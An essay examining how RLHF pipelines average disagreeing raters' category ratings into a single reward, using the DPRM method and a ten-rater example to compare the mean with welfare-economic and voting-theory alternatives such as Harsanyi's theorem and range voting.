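# Averaging raters' preferences into one reward: the welfare assumptions behind the mean, and the alternatives

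## How a spread of ratings becomes one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. These people, called raters, often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets in which several raters had judged the same pairs of responses. They found conflicting preferences in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements concerned matters on which people can reasonably differ, such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request.

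Training still needs one number per response, so somebody has to choose how to combine ten opinions. A simple choice is to give every possible rating a number and take the mean. Welfare economists, who study when one outcome is better than another for a whole group, have argued about this kind of step for most of a century. Adding up people's satisfaction makes sense only if a unit of one person's satisfaction can be compared with a unit of another's, and many economists have doubted that anyone can establish this. Other rules need different comparisons, or none. Maximin ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Rank-based rules use only each person's order of preference, and the Nash product multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. These rules can favour different responses on the same ratings, so the choice between them affects what a trained model writes.

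### How human feedback trains a model

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides what usually follows into three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate responses that people have written. Good written responses are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct response to copy. Developers therefore next ask people to compare responses, which people find easier than writing them. In one example from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma"; another's names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date. The rater prefers the second.

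The developers fit a reward model to many such choices. This network, usually a language model with a new output layer, returns a single number for any prompt and response. Raters can judge only a sample of responses, so developers use the reward model to estimate how they would judge the far larger number that come up in training.

In the last stage the developers train the policy, which is the language model considered as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training makes high-reward responses more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process can push the policy towards responses that score well only because of faults in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, and look for the policy that maximises

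$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response and r its reward. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy π matches a reference policy (usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning) and grows as the two come apart. Beta sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, from which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start their own analysis:

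$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against a competitor by e, about 2.7. An advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. So the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that when the penalty is weak, small errors in combining raters' judgements can turn into large shifts in what the model produces. (They write the strength of the penalty as 1/β, so their beta runs the opposite way.)

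*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists combining raters' judgments as a separate step, after raters have judged the outputs and before anyone fits the reward model. Many developers take a majority vote, so a pair of responses that splits the raters six to four enters the training data exactly as one on which they all agree.

### Six categories and a reward table

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, introduced the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM), which keeps the split in raters' preferences until the last step. The design is early by the standards of the field, and they tested it only on small models. But they published every number used in the calculation, which makes it a convenient example of averaging.

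A DPRM rater judges each response by itself and assigns it to one of six categories, which combine three grades of helpfulness with either "harmless" or "harmful". "Neutral helpful" means the response gives the necessary information without much value or insight. "Harmful" covers incorrect or misleading information that might cause confusion or other bad consequences, so it includes responses that most people wouldn't call dangerous.

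Each rater's vote is a list of six entries, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the rest. Adding the lists and dividing by the number of raters gives the vote shares. If eight raters out of ten choose "helpful, harmless" and two choose "neutral helpful, harmless", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 for those categories and 0 for the other four. Li and colleagues describe a "Bayesian updater" for raters who arrive later, but its formula is equivalent to recounting with one more vote. Every rater counts equally, and the shares don't show who voted for what.

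The designers then assign a reward to each category, as shown in the table below. Li and colleagues also score each label separately (helpful 1, neutral helpful 0.5, not helpful −1, harmless 0, harmful −3). The right-hand column adds the two label scores for each category, a sum that does not appear in the paper.

| Rating category | Reward | Sum of the single scores |
|---|---|---|
| helpful, harmless | 1 | 1 |
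| neutral helpful, harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not helpful, harmless | −1 | −1 |
| helpful, harmful | −1 | −2 |
| neutral helpful, harmful | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| not helpful, harmful | −3 | −4 |

The harmless rows agree with the sums. The harmful rows are all exactly one point above them, as if "harmful" subtracted 2 points instead of 3. Li and colleagues refer the reader to an appendix for the derivation of the rewards, but the appendix defines the labels without deriving the rewards. The table also gives −1 to both a useless but safe response and a useful but harmful one. If every rater who chose one of these categories had chosen the other, the response's final reward would be the same.

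That final reward is the expected reward, the sum over categories of each vote share times its number in the table:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i\, r_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of raters who chose category i and $r_i$ its reward. From here on the method is ordinary RLHF. Li and colleagues subtract the KL penalty and train the policy on the result with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm.

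### Ten raters, three responses

Suppose ten raters judge three responses, P, Q and R, to one prompt. Their votes can be averaged into a reward or combined using other rules.

| Response | Votes | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | rater 1: "not helpful, harmful" (−3); raters 2 to 10: "helpful, harmless" (1) | (9 − 3) / 10 | 0.6 |
| Q | all ten: "neutral helpful, harmless" (0.5) | 5 / 10 | 0.5 |
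| R | raters 1 to 6: "helpful, harmless" (1); raters 7 to 10: "not helpful, harmless" (−1) | (6 − 4) / 10 | 0.2 |

The mean ranks P first, then Q, then R. P wins even though one rater found it both useless and harmful, because nine ratings of 1 outweigh a single −3. Its narrow lead over Q depends on the unexplained extra point in the table. If the designers had used the plain sum of −4 for rater 1's verdict, P would have scored 0.5 and tied with Q.

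Most reward models work from different evidence and can arrive at a different order. They use pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Developers pool all raters' choices and fit one reward function to them. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit unchanged, so such choices determine the differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

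If each rater's choices follow from the ratings in the example, raters 1 to 6 prefer R to Q, and the other four prefer Q to R. A reward fitted to this pair alone puts R ahead of Q by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, while the mean of the rated categories puts Q ahead of R by 0.3. The results differ because the pairwise choices show that raters 7 to 10 liked R less than Q, but not that they found R no help at all. Rated categories keep that information, but a designer has to decide what value to give "no help at all". Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, fitting one reward to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn competitor.

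### What Li and colleagues tested

Raters aren't available to rate every new response during training, so the reward model in DPRM has to predict the vote shares. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for this kind of task, gives some very different mistakes the same score. Suppose 90% of raters would call a response "helpful, harmless" and 10% would call it "neutral helpful, harmless". A prediction that misplaces the 10% under "not helpful, harmless" gets the same cross-entropy as one that misplaces it under "not helpful, harmful". Li and colleagues preferred an optimal-transport loss, which is the least total distance the predicted shares must move to match the true ones, where the distance between two categories is the difference between their rewards. This loss is 0.15 when the 10% is misplaced under "not helpful, harmless" and 0.35 when it is misplaced under "not helpful, harmful".

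The method therefore uses the reward table twice, in the error measure and in the weighted sum. The error measure also doesn't penalize a reward model for confusing "not helpful, harmless" with "helpful, harmful", since both have a reward of −1.

Li and colleagues got their ratings from a commercial language model rather than from people. They took 12,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, 8,000 from its helpfulness part and 4,000 from its harmlessness part. The model rated each response, which gave 24,000 training distributions. The researchers first asked it to represent a wide range of people's thoughts and to divide 100% among the six categories. For the response that Anthropic's raters had rejected, they included the preferred response's shares in the prompt and stated that the rejected one should come out worse. They then asked for the votes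 of set personas, among them a strict scientist, a kindergarten teacher, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist, and added these votes to the tally. They also softened any unanimous result slightly, for example from 100% to 99.9%. The training data is therefore a language model's estimate of how people differ, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has inherent biases.

In the test most relevant to real people, human judges compared responses from five versions of Llama 2 7B to prompts from outside the training data and chose the best of the five. They chose the version trained with the optimal-transport loss 29.7% of the time, the version trained with an ordinary reward model 17.0% of the time, and the version with no reinforcement learning 13.6% of the time. Random choice would give each version 20%. The other two versions also used DPRM, but with different error measures. The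 one based on the Wasserstein distance, which is closely related to the optimal-transport loss, won 21.9% of the time, and the one based on cross-entropy won 17.8%.

I would not credit averaging with the gain, and the cross-entropy figure is the reason.

That version averages over the same six categories with the same reward table, and human judges chose it only slightly more often than the ordinary reward model. When the judge was a language model prompted as an artist, the version won 10.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model won 25.5%. All three DPRM versions end in the same weighted sum, so the experiment compares ways of training a reward model. Neither the experiment nor the paper's theorems compare the mean with maximin, a rank-based rule or any other alternative.

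### Rating distributions in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly worked on describing the spread better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts their methods into models that predict a mean and a variance, models that predict a probability for each category (as DPRM does), and ensembles of several reward models.

Zhang and colleagues used labels from real annotators, which DPRM lacked, to build a mean-and-variance model and a five-category model. Both models still rank responses by expected score, and they use the spread separately to flag divisive responses. The five-category model, for instance, multiplies the predicted probability of the lowest score by that of the highest. It scored 0.65 at detecting divisive pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Reward models with a single output scored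 just below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues left training a policy on such distributions to future work.

Pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine the means or standard deviations in a mean-and-variance model, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice the same. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels per response, which record whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality. When they used the model to select the best of several sampled responses, scoring by a low quantile (the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation) worked better than scoring by a high one. They do not specify in the main text which statistic the policy training maximises.

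Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that DPRM's few categories are too coarse. Their reward model generates a sample of possible rewards, 32 in the standard setting, and can represent a spread with several separate peaks. Human ratings look like that quite often. In one set of repeated ratings, 24% of responses received both low and high marks for helpfulness, as R does in the ten-rater example. Yet Wang and colleagues reduce the sample to its mean when training the policy. For selecting the best of several responses, they also tried the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which produced consistent but very small gains across their tests. With 32 candidates, it raised the score on one benchmark from 57.64 to 57.80.

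A spread can also come from a single language model that scores responses in place of a person, because the model assigns a probability to each possible score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean score, weighted by these probabilities, beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. Subtracting a measure of downside risk from the mean often did slightly better still. This is decent evidence for using the mean to summarize one model's uncertainty, but weak evidence about people who disagree, because on one of the two benchmarks the researchers computed accuracy only from the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which human judges were unanimous.

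Several systems of 2026 take the same step. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model for generated images that predicts a distribution over score bins and takes the expected score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, merge the distributions of several AI judges before computing one final score. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, train a policy on the expected 1-to-5 ratings of two AI judges, giving more weight to the judge whose probabilities are more concentrated. They also tested a plain average, which did poorly. On a medical benchmark, the policy trained on it scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 achieved with each judge alone. Neutralising the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Strong disagreement among AI judges may well be a sign of error, and dropping those responses is sensible. Applying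 the same filter to human raters would remove contested responses from training.

Calibrated automatic raters are an exception because they do not average rated categories. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train a language model to predict what share of a population would prefer one response to another, so an 80/20 split is recorded as 0.8 rather than as a win for the majority's choice. The method uses no reward table, and its output doesn't measure how strongly anyone holds a preference. The population is again synthetic, with labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted with randomly chosen personas.

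Hahami and colleagues connect several of these options with one formula for the reward that training should use when the reward itself is uncertain:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

As beta grows very large, the result approaches the mean, and as it shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the lowest reward in the distribution. Between these limits, a wider spread lowers the reward. Hahami and colleagues are thinking of several estimates of one unknown quantity, where the penalty is a form of caution. If the ten numbers for response P were estimates of its true quality, the −3 might be a mistake that more data could reveal. In the ten-rater example, however, the numbers are ten people's verdicts. More data would not change the fact that rater 1 found the response useless and harmful, and how much this should count against the other nine verdicts is a question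 about welfare.

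## The average as a utilitarian sum

The mean answers that question by giving rater 1's verdict a weight of exactly one tenth. The formula for the expected reward obscures this a little, because it adds over categories and not over people. Each vote share, though, is a count of people divided by the size of the panel. Write $c_k$ for the category that rater k chooses for a response, $v(c)$ for the number that the reward table attaches to category c, and n for the number of raters. Then

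$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}s_i\,r_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\#\{k: c_k=i\}}{n}\,v(i)\;=\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}v(c_k)$$

The last expression has one term per rater, and every term comes from the same shared table.

If those numbers measure how good the response is for each rater, the formula is average utilitarianism, the view that the better of two outcomes is the one with higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues use this sense when they call the expected reward across annotators "utilitarian welfare", and they describe maximising it as a standard goal. If the numbers are marks on a ballot, the formula is score voting, also known as range voting, in which every voter marks every candidate on a fixed scale and the candidate with the highest total wins.

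With a fixed panel, the sum and the mean rank responses identically. The rankings can differ when some responses have more raters than others, which can happen in DPRM because late votes may arrive for one response and not for another. Twenty ratings of 0.5 add up to 10, while ten ratings that average 0.6 add up to 6. Dividing by n, the number of raters, avoids favouring a response just because more people rated it.

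### Utilities or votes

The arithmetic is the same whether the average is read as a vote or as a judgement about welfare, but the standards for judging it differ. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) sharply distinguish political decisions from judgements about social welfare, although both have the same formal structure. A voting procedure has to take people's preferences as they are and deal with voters who manipulate it. Someone judging welfare can choose what to record about each person, and this need not be utility. It could be life expectancy or the set of opportunities open to the person.

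Utilities can take any value, but marks in range voting are bounded, so no voter can dictate the result by giving an enormous number. Macé (2015) draws this distinction in *Voting with Evaluations*. The bound matters for the reward table because it limits each rater's influence. In the ten-rater example, one person can move the mean by at most 0.4, by switching from the best category to the worst.

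Suppose that P did rater 1 serious harm, and that an accurate rating would be −10 in the table's units. P's average would then be −0.1, far below Q's 0.5. But the lowest allowed rating is −3, so P wins. A utilitarian would see this as a measurement error, but a designer who thinks of ratings as votes would see the limit as a safeguard against exaggeration. Rater 1 wants Q to beat P, has already given P the lowest rating, and can only exaggerate now by rating Q higher. Raising that rating from 0.5 to 1 lifts Q's mean to 0.55, still below P's 0.6.

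Raters who exaggerate as a group can move the mean further. Raters 1 to 6 prefer R to Q. If all six marked Q "not helpful, harmful", its mean would drop to −1.6 and R would easily overtake it. Macé's results assume sincere ballots. That assumption is fairly safe for paid raters who will never use the trained model, but less safe for users who rate the responses of a product they rely on. Li and colleagues describe their simulated ratings as a miniature of the data that providers collect from such users online.

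### What the sum takes for granted

Although each rater has the same weight, 1/n, whoever recruits the raters determines how much weight each kind of reaction gets. If a share w of the panel reacts to P as rater 1 did, and everyone else finds it helpful and harmless, P scores 1 − 4w. It beats Q as long as w is below one in eight. In the example w is one in ten, so P wins, but with two such people on the panel of ten it would have scored 0.2 and lost.

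*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a policy trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. In DPRM, whoever writes the persona list takes the place of the person who recruits raters, and nothing in the method requires the mix of personas to match the mix of users.

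The mean is also anonymous, meaning that it stays the same if two raters swap verdicts. This is hard to fault as a principle about welfare, since a person's name is no reason to count their interests for more. It is more debatable for ratings, because they reflect what raters know as well as their interests. If the prompt is about mixing two medicines and rater 1 is the only pharmacist on the panel, that rater's −3 still gets only one tenth of the weight.

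Under the strong Pareto principle, a response is better than another if at least one person rates it higher and nobody rates it lower. The mean satisfies this if "higher" refers to the numbers in the table. It can fail if "higher" refers to what raters prefer, because the table gives −1 to both a useless but safe answer and a useful but misleading one, so the two would tie even if all ten raters preferred the first. The principle doesn't rank P, Q and R, because in every pair at least one rater favors each response. The mean's ranking of the three therefore comes entirely from its other assumptions.

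One of these is separability, under which people who rate two responses alike don't affect which one ranks higher. Raters 2 to 6 give both P and R a 1, so P's lead of 0.4 comes entirely from the other five, and would be the same if raters 2 to 6 had called both responses useless. Some sensible rules lack this property, including the median, as Macé shows with three voters and grades from "Excellent" to "To Reject". Voter 1 grades candidate U "Good" and candidate V "Very Good". Voter 2 grades U "Poor" and V "Very Poor". Voter 3 grades the two candidates alike but still decides the result. V has the better median if voter 3 grades both "Excellent", and U does if voter 3 grades both "To Reject".

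There is a good argument for separability when the people concerned are far removed from the choice. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999), a survey of the mathematical case for utilitarianism, discusses a weak version that covers only people whose lives are over and went equally well under either option. It would be odd if today's choice depended on how happy the dead were. But separability also excludes any concern for relative position. Someone who thinks rater 1's bad experience is worse because the other nine did well has to take those nine into account, including the ones who are indifferent.

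Finally, the sum doesn't depend on how gains are spread among raters. A response that one rater calls "not helpful, harmful", two call "neutral helpful, harmless" and seven call "helpful, harmless" has a mean of 0.5. It ties with Q, which all ten find adequate. This matters more if the same person keeps losing. If ten prompts each get a response with P's ratings and rater 1 is dissatisfied every time, that rater's ratings add up to −30 and each other rater's to 10. If a different rater is dissatisfied each time, every rater's ratings add up to 6. The average reward is 0.6 in both cases.

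Utilitarians can still favour an even spread of *goods*. When an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, maximising total utility tends to equalise incomes. The reward table has a similar feature, because falling from "neutral helpful, harmless" to "not helpful, harmless" lowers the reward by 1.5, while rising to "helpful, harmless" raises it by only 0.5. A response that splits the panel evenly between the higher and lower of these categories scores 0, well below Q. So averaging with this table favours agreement on a middling response over some kinds of split, which is why R loses to Q.

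Whether that preference reflects people's utilities or an added concern for the badly off is impossible to tell from the numbers. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, for three or more people, four conditions (anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and continuity, which excludes sudden jumps in the ranking) lead to a rule of the form

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(u_k)$$

where $u_k$ is person k's utility and g is some continuous, increasing function. They call such rules generalised utilitarianism. The plain sum is the case where g is a straight line. If g flattens out as utility rises, gains to the badly off count for more. Li and colleagues' −3 could be an estimate of how bad a harmful answer is, or a milder estimate with some extra weight for whoever receives it.

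The difference matters if someone wants to add such a weight. One rule in this family multiplies every utility below zero by a constant greater than 1. If the numbers in the table are utilities, any constant above 4/3 puts Q ahead of P. If −3 already includes the extra weight, applying the constant counts the same concern twice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for the plain sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It uses "utility" in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who measured utilities through choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method with fruit. If you like bananas best and coconuts least, the method assigns a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. The utility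 of a strawberry is then the probability s at which you would be indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives you a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If your preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the value of any gamble to you is its expected utility.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result compactly. Suppose that every individual's preferences between gambles have this form, and that society's preferences do too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

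$$U=\sum_k a_k u_k+b$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people is short. Ann gets utility a from an apple, Bob gets utility s from a strawberry, and both get 0 from a coconut. Write W(a, s) for the social value of giving Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and set W(0, 0) to zero. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both people are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be as well:

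$$\tfrac12 W(a,s)+\tfrac12 W(0,0)=\tfrac12 W(a,0)+\tfrac12 W(0,s)$$

So W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s). Ann is also indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a, so W(a, 0) equals a multiplied by the social value of giving her a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so W(a, s) is a weighted sum of a and s.

An egalitarian would object to treating the two tosses as equally good, because the first leaves Ann and Bob either both well off or both badly off, while the second is certain to leave one worse off than the other. Treating them as equally good removes the concern for how utility is spread before any utilities are added. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles, which is enough to block the proof.

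Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, shows that the signs of the weights depend on which version of the Pareto principle the theorem assumes. If society only has to be indifferent when everyone is, some weights can be negative, so society could count a person's gain as a loss. If society must also regard an option as at least as good whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. Strong Pareto makes all the weights positive, but even this doesn't make them equal.

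The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights could also depend on the particular utilities being added, whereas classical utilitarians weight everyone equally whatever their utilities are. Mongin answered with a version of the theorem that covers all possible lists of utility functions at once. With an extra independence condition, the same weights must apply to every list, and anonymity can then make them equal. Whether different people's utilities have a common unit is still disputed.

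Another of Harsanyi's arguments is closer to the phrase "expected reward". In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, he imagines someone judging a society in which they have "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". The expected value of that gamble is the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. In the example, choosing P means accepting a nine-in-ten chance of an experience worth 1 and a one-in-ten chance of one worth −3, for an expected value of 0.6. Choosing Q gives 0.5 for certain.

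Both arguments need utilities measured by gambles, but the reward table assigns numbers to category labels. Suppose those numbers were such utilities. "Neutral helpful, harmless" lies seven eighths of the way from −3 to 1, so every rater would have to be indifferent between an adequate answer and a gamble with an 87.5% chance of a helpful, harmless answer and a 12.5% chance of a useless, harmful one. "Not helpful, harmless" lies halfway, so a useless but safe answer would have to be worth the same as a coin toss between the best category and the worst. Someone who wants a limerick might prefer the toss, but someone asking about a dose of medicine surely wouldn't. Li and colleagues did not ask their simulated raters about gambles, and they use one table for every prompt.

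The theorem's premise about society fits better. The reward term in the training objective is an expectation over responses, as the theorem requires, although adding the KL penalty means the full objective no longer has this form. The Pareto condition also holds if the numbers in the table are correct. Only the premise about individuals is missing.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as the reason to learn a reward function that adds up users' utilities, but acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are defined over outcomes known for certain, not over lotteries as the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for RLHF, and doesn't prove that rewards should be added up.

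*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, argues that an AI which adds a separate concern for equality to the sum risks making a choice that everybody opposes. The post is about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One commenter replied with a case about fairness, in which one agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. An AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting would has to prefer an even lottery between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain, and no expected-utility maximiser can have that preference. The theorem is valid, but a designer who cares about this kind of fairness has a reason to reject its premise about society.

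### A route without gambles

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) derives the equal-weight sum without any mention of risk, more than two decades after Harsanyi. D'Aspremont and Gevers look for a rule that turns any list of individual utility functions over at least three options into a ranking of those options. Utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The first two are strong Pareto and anonymity. The third, independence, requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities people get from those two. The fourth, an informational condition, requires the ranking to stay the same if we add a different constant to each person's utilities or multiply everyone's by the same positive number.

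The conditions can be used together to compare two options that give two people utilities of (3, 0) and (1, 2). By anonymity, (3, 0) is as good as (0, 3), so we can compare (0, 3) with (1, 2) instead. The information condition allows us to subtract 2 from the second person's utility in both options, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in who gets what, so by anonymity they are equally good. The original options must therefore be equally good too, even though they have only their total of 3 in common.

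Ratings from a shared table meet most of these conditions. The mean is anonymous, and it satisfies strong Pareto apart from the tie at −1. It also satisfies independence, since the score of each response depends on its own ratings alone. (The simulated ratings in DPRM are less clean on this point, since those for a rejected response depended partly on those for the preferred one.)

The information condition, however, is meant to exclude comparisons of who is better off than whom, and d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that it builds in utilitarianism's "complete lack of concern" for the distribution of utility. A shared table makes those comparisons possible. If rater 1's −3 and rater 2's 1 come from the same scale, rater 1 is worse off than rater 2 under P. A designer who accepts this comparison has no reason to adopt a condition that forbids using it, and without the condition the theorem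 no longer singles out the sum. If the designer doesn't accept the comparison, they can keep the condition, but they then need another justification for using one table for everybody.

### Axioms for range voting

Treating ratings as votes can avoid these difficulties, because everyone marks the same ballot and the marks don't have to measure anything inside the voter. Macé works out what justifies adding the marks up. He calls a rule additively separable if it gives every grade a value and ranks candidates by the total. The reward table nearly fits this definition, but Macé requires a better grade to have a strictly higher value, and two of the table's categories are tied. Merging those categories solves this. Adding 3 to every reward and dividing by 4 then turns the table into a range-voting ballot from 0 to 1 with only five permitted marks: 1, 0.875, 0.5, 0.375 and 0. P, Q and R score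 0.9, 0.875 and 0.8.

When at least three voters can each give any mark from 0 to 1, anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability are together equivalent to additive separability. This is the ballot version of the theorem about generalised utilitarianism, and it also does not fix the value of each mark. Two further conditions make the values equal to the marks themselves. Two tied candidates must still tie after all their marks shrink by the same factor. They must also still tie if every mark x becomes 1 − x, so that a vote of 0.9 for a candidate counts the same as a vote of 0.1 against.

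The case for adding is weaker when the grades are a short list of verbal categories. Anonymity, strong Pareto and separability guarantee that some table of values reproduces the ranking only if there are at most three grades. Macé gives a counterexample with two voters and grades 1 to 4, in which (2, 2) beats (1, 3), (1, 4) beats (2, 3), and (3, 3) beats (2, 4). The three winning pairs together contain the same grades as the three losing pairs (one 1, two 2s, two 3s and one 4), so no table of values can give every winning pair the higher total. A designer with six categories, or five after merging, could therefore accept all three conditions and still reject every reward table.

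Macé's positive result for finite lists uses a compensation condition. If one voter raises a candidate by one grade and another lowers the same candidate by one grade, the candidate's standing must not change. Together with strong Pareto, this condition leaves only one rule, which gives the grades equally spaced values and adds them. The reward table breaks the condition. If, starting from Q, one rater moves up to "helpful, harmless" and another moves down to "not helpful, harmless", the first change adds 0.5 to the total and the second subtracts 1.5, so the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Macé's theorem supports adding grades with equal steps, so DPRM's uneven steps would need a separate argument.

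### Two claims about what people favour

Li and colleagues also offer mathematical support. Their main theorem states that one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its ratings are closer, as measured by optimal transport, to those of an ideal response that everyone would call "helpful, harmless". They conclude that maximising the reward is equivalent to producing responses that the population favours more.

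The theorem is true, but only because the two quantities are the same number in different forms. To turn any set of ratings into the ideal, one has to move every vote to the top category. Moving a vote from category i costs 1 − $r_i$, the difference between the two rewards. The distance is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}s_i\,(1-r_i)\;=\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{6}s_i\,r_i\;=\;1-r(x,y)$$

The values for P, Q and R are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The identity can't justify the designers' choice of table, because the table defines the distance. It would still hold if they had set the lowest reward at −300 or put "helpful, harmful" at 0.9.

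Their other claim, a proposition, is that if a larger percentage of the population favours one response over another, that response earns the higher reward. This claim is substantive but false. Six of the ten raters prefer R to Q, yet R scores 0.2 and Q scores 0.5. The claim also fails if "favours" means "puts in the top category", since 60% of raters put R there and nobody puts Q there.

Much larger majorities can lose. Suppose eight of ten raters call response A "helpful, harmless" and response B "neutral helpful, harmless", while the other two call A "not helpful, harmful" and B "helpful, harmless". A averages 0.2 and B averages 0.6, so B wins. Distinct rewards in the table differ by at least 0.5 and at most 4, so when every rater gives the two responses different rewards, a majority is certain to win only if it exceeds eight ninths of the raters.

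In their proof, Li and colleagues assume what they set out to prove. They begin with a response that is "more widely accepted", then restate this formally as a smaller distance from the ideal. Since that distance is 1 minus the reward, a smaller distance already means a higher reward. A weaker claim would be correct, that one response has a higher mean than another if, for every level of the table, at least as many raters place it at that level or higher, and for some level more do. But no two of P, Q and R meet this condition.

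The mean lets two strong objections outweigh eight mild preferences, while majority rule ignores how strongly people object. This isn't an argument against averaging itself, and many people would consider it a point in averaging's favour. But it does mean that the paper's description of its method as producing responses favoured by more of the population is wrong.

### What a histogram of ratings keeps

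DPRM stores the vote shares for each response, in effect a histogram. A developer can use these to compute the mean, the median, the lowest rating, the product of the ratings above some zero point, or a sum that gives extra weight to bad experiences. The histogram is enough for any rule that scores a response from its own ratings and ignores who gave them, so a developer who has saved the shares can switch between such rules without collecting new data.

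Without the raters' identities, though, the histogram doesn't show how each rater ranked the responses. Suppose three raters give response A ratings of 1, 0.5 and −1, in that order. If they give response B 0.5, −1 and 1, two of the three prefer A. If they give B −1, 1 and 0.5, two of the three prefer B. Both cases produce the same histograms, so any score computed from the histograms is also the same.

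Rules that adjust for each rater's habits have the same problem. Relative utilitarianism, which Macé includes as a benchmark, rescales each voter's marks so that their favourite candidate gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. With the individual ratings from the example, P averages 0.9, R 0.6 and Q about 0.39. R now beats Q because raters 2 to 6 mark Q half a point below the other two responses, and rescaling turns that half point into the full distance from 0 to 1. The three histograms alone don't contain enough information for this calculation.

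Pairwise comparisons keep that order but not the sizes of the differences. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical shares of wins while differing in total welfare. In the comparison of R with Q, six raters gain 0.5 each from R and four lose 1.5 each, so Q's total is higher by 3. If the four had lost only 0.5 each, R's total would be higher by 1, but each rater's choice would be unchanged.

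Keeping each rater's ratings under an identifier that stays the same across prompts would preserve both kinds of information and show whether the same people are dissatisfied every time. This is impossible for part of DPRM's training data, because the language model's initial estimates of the shares do not come from individual raters, real or simulated.

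## The numbers attached to the categories

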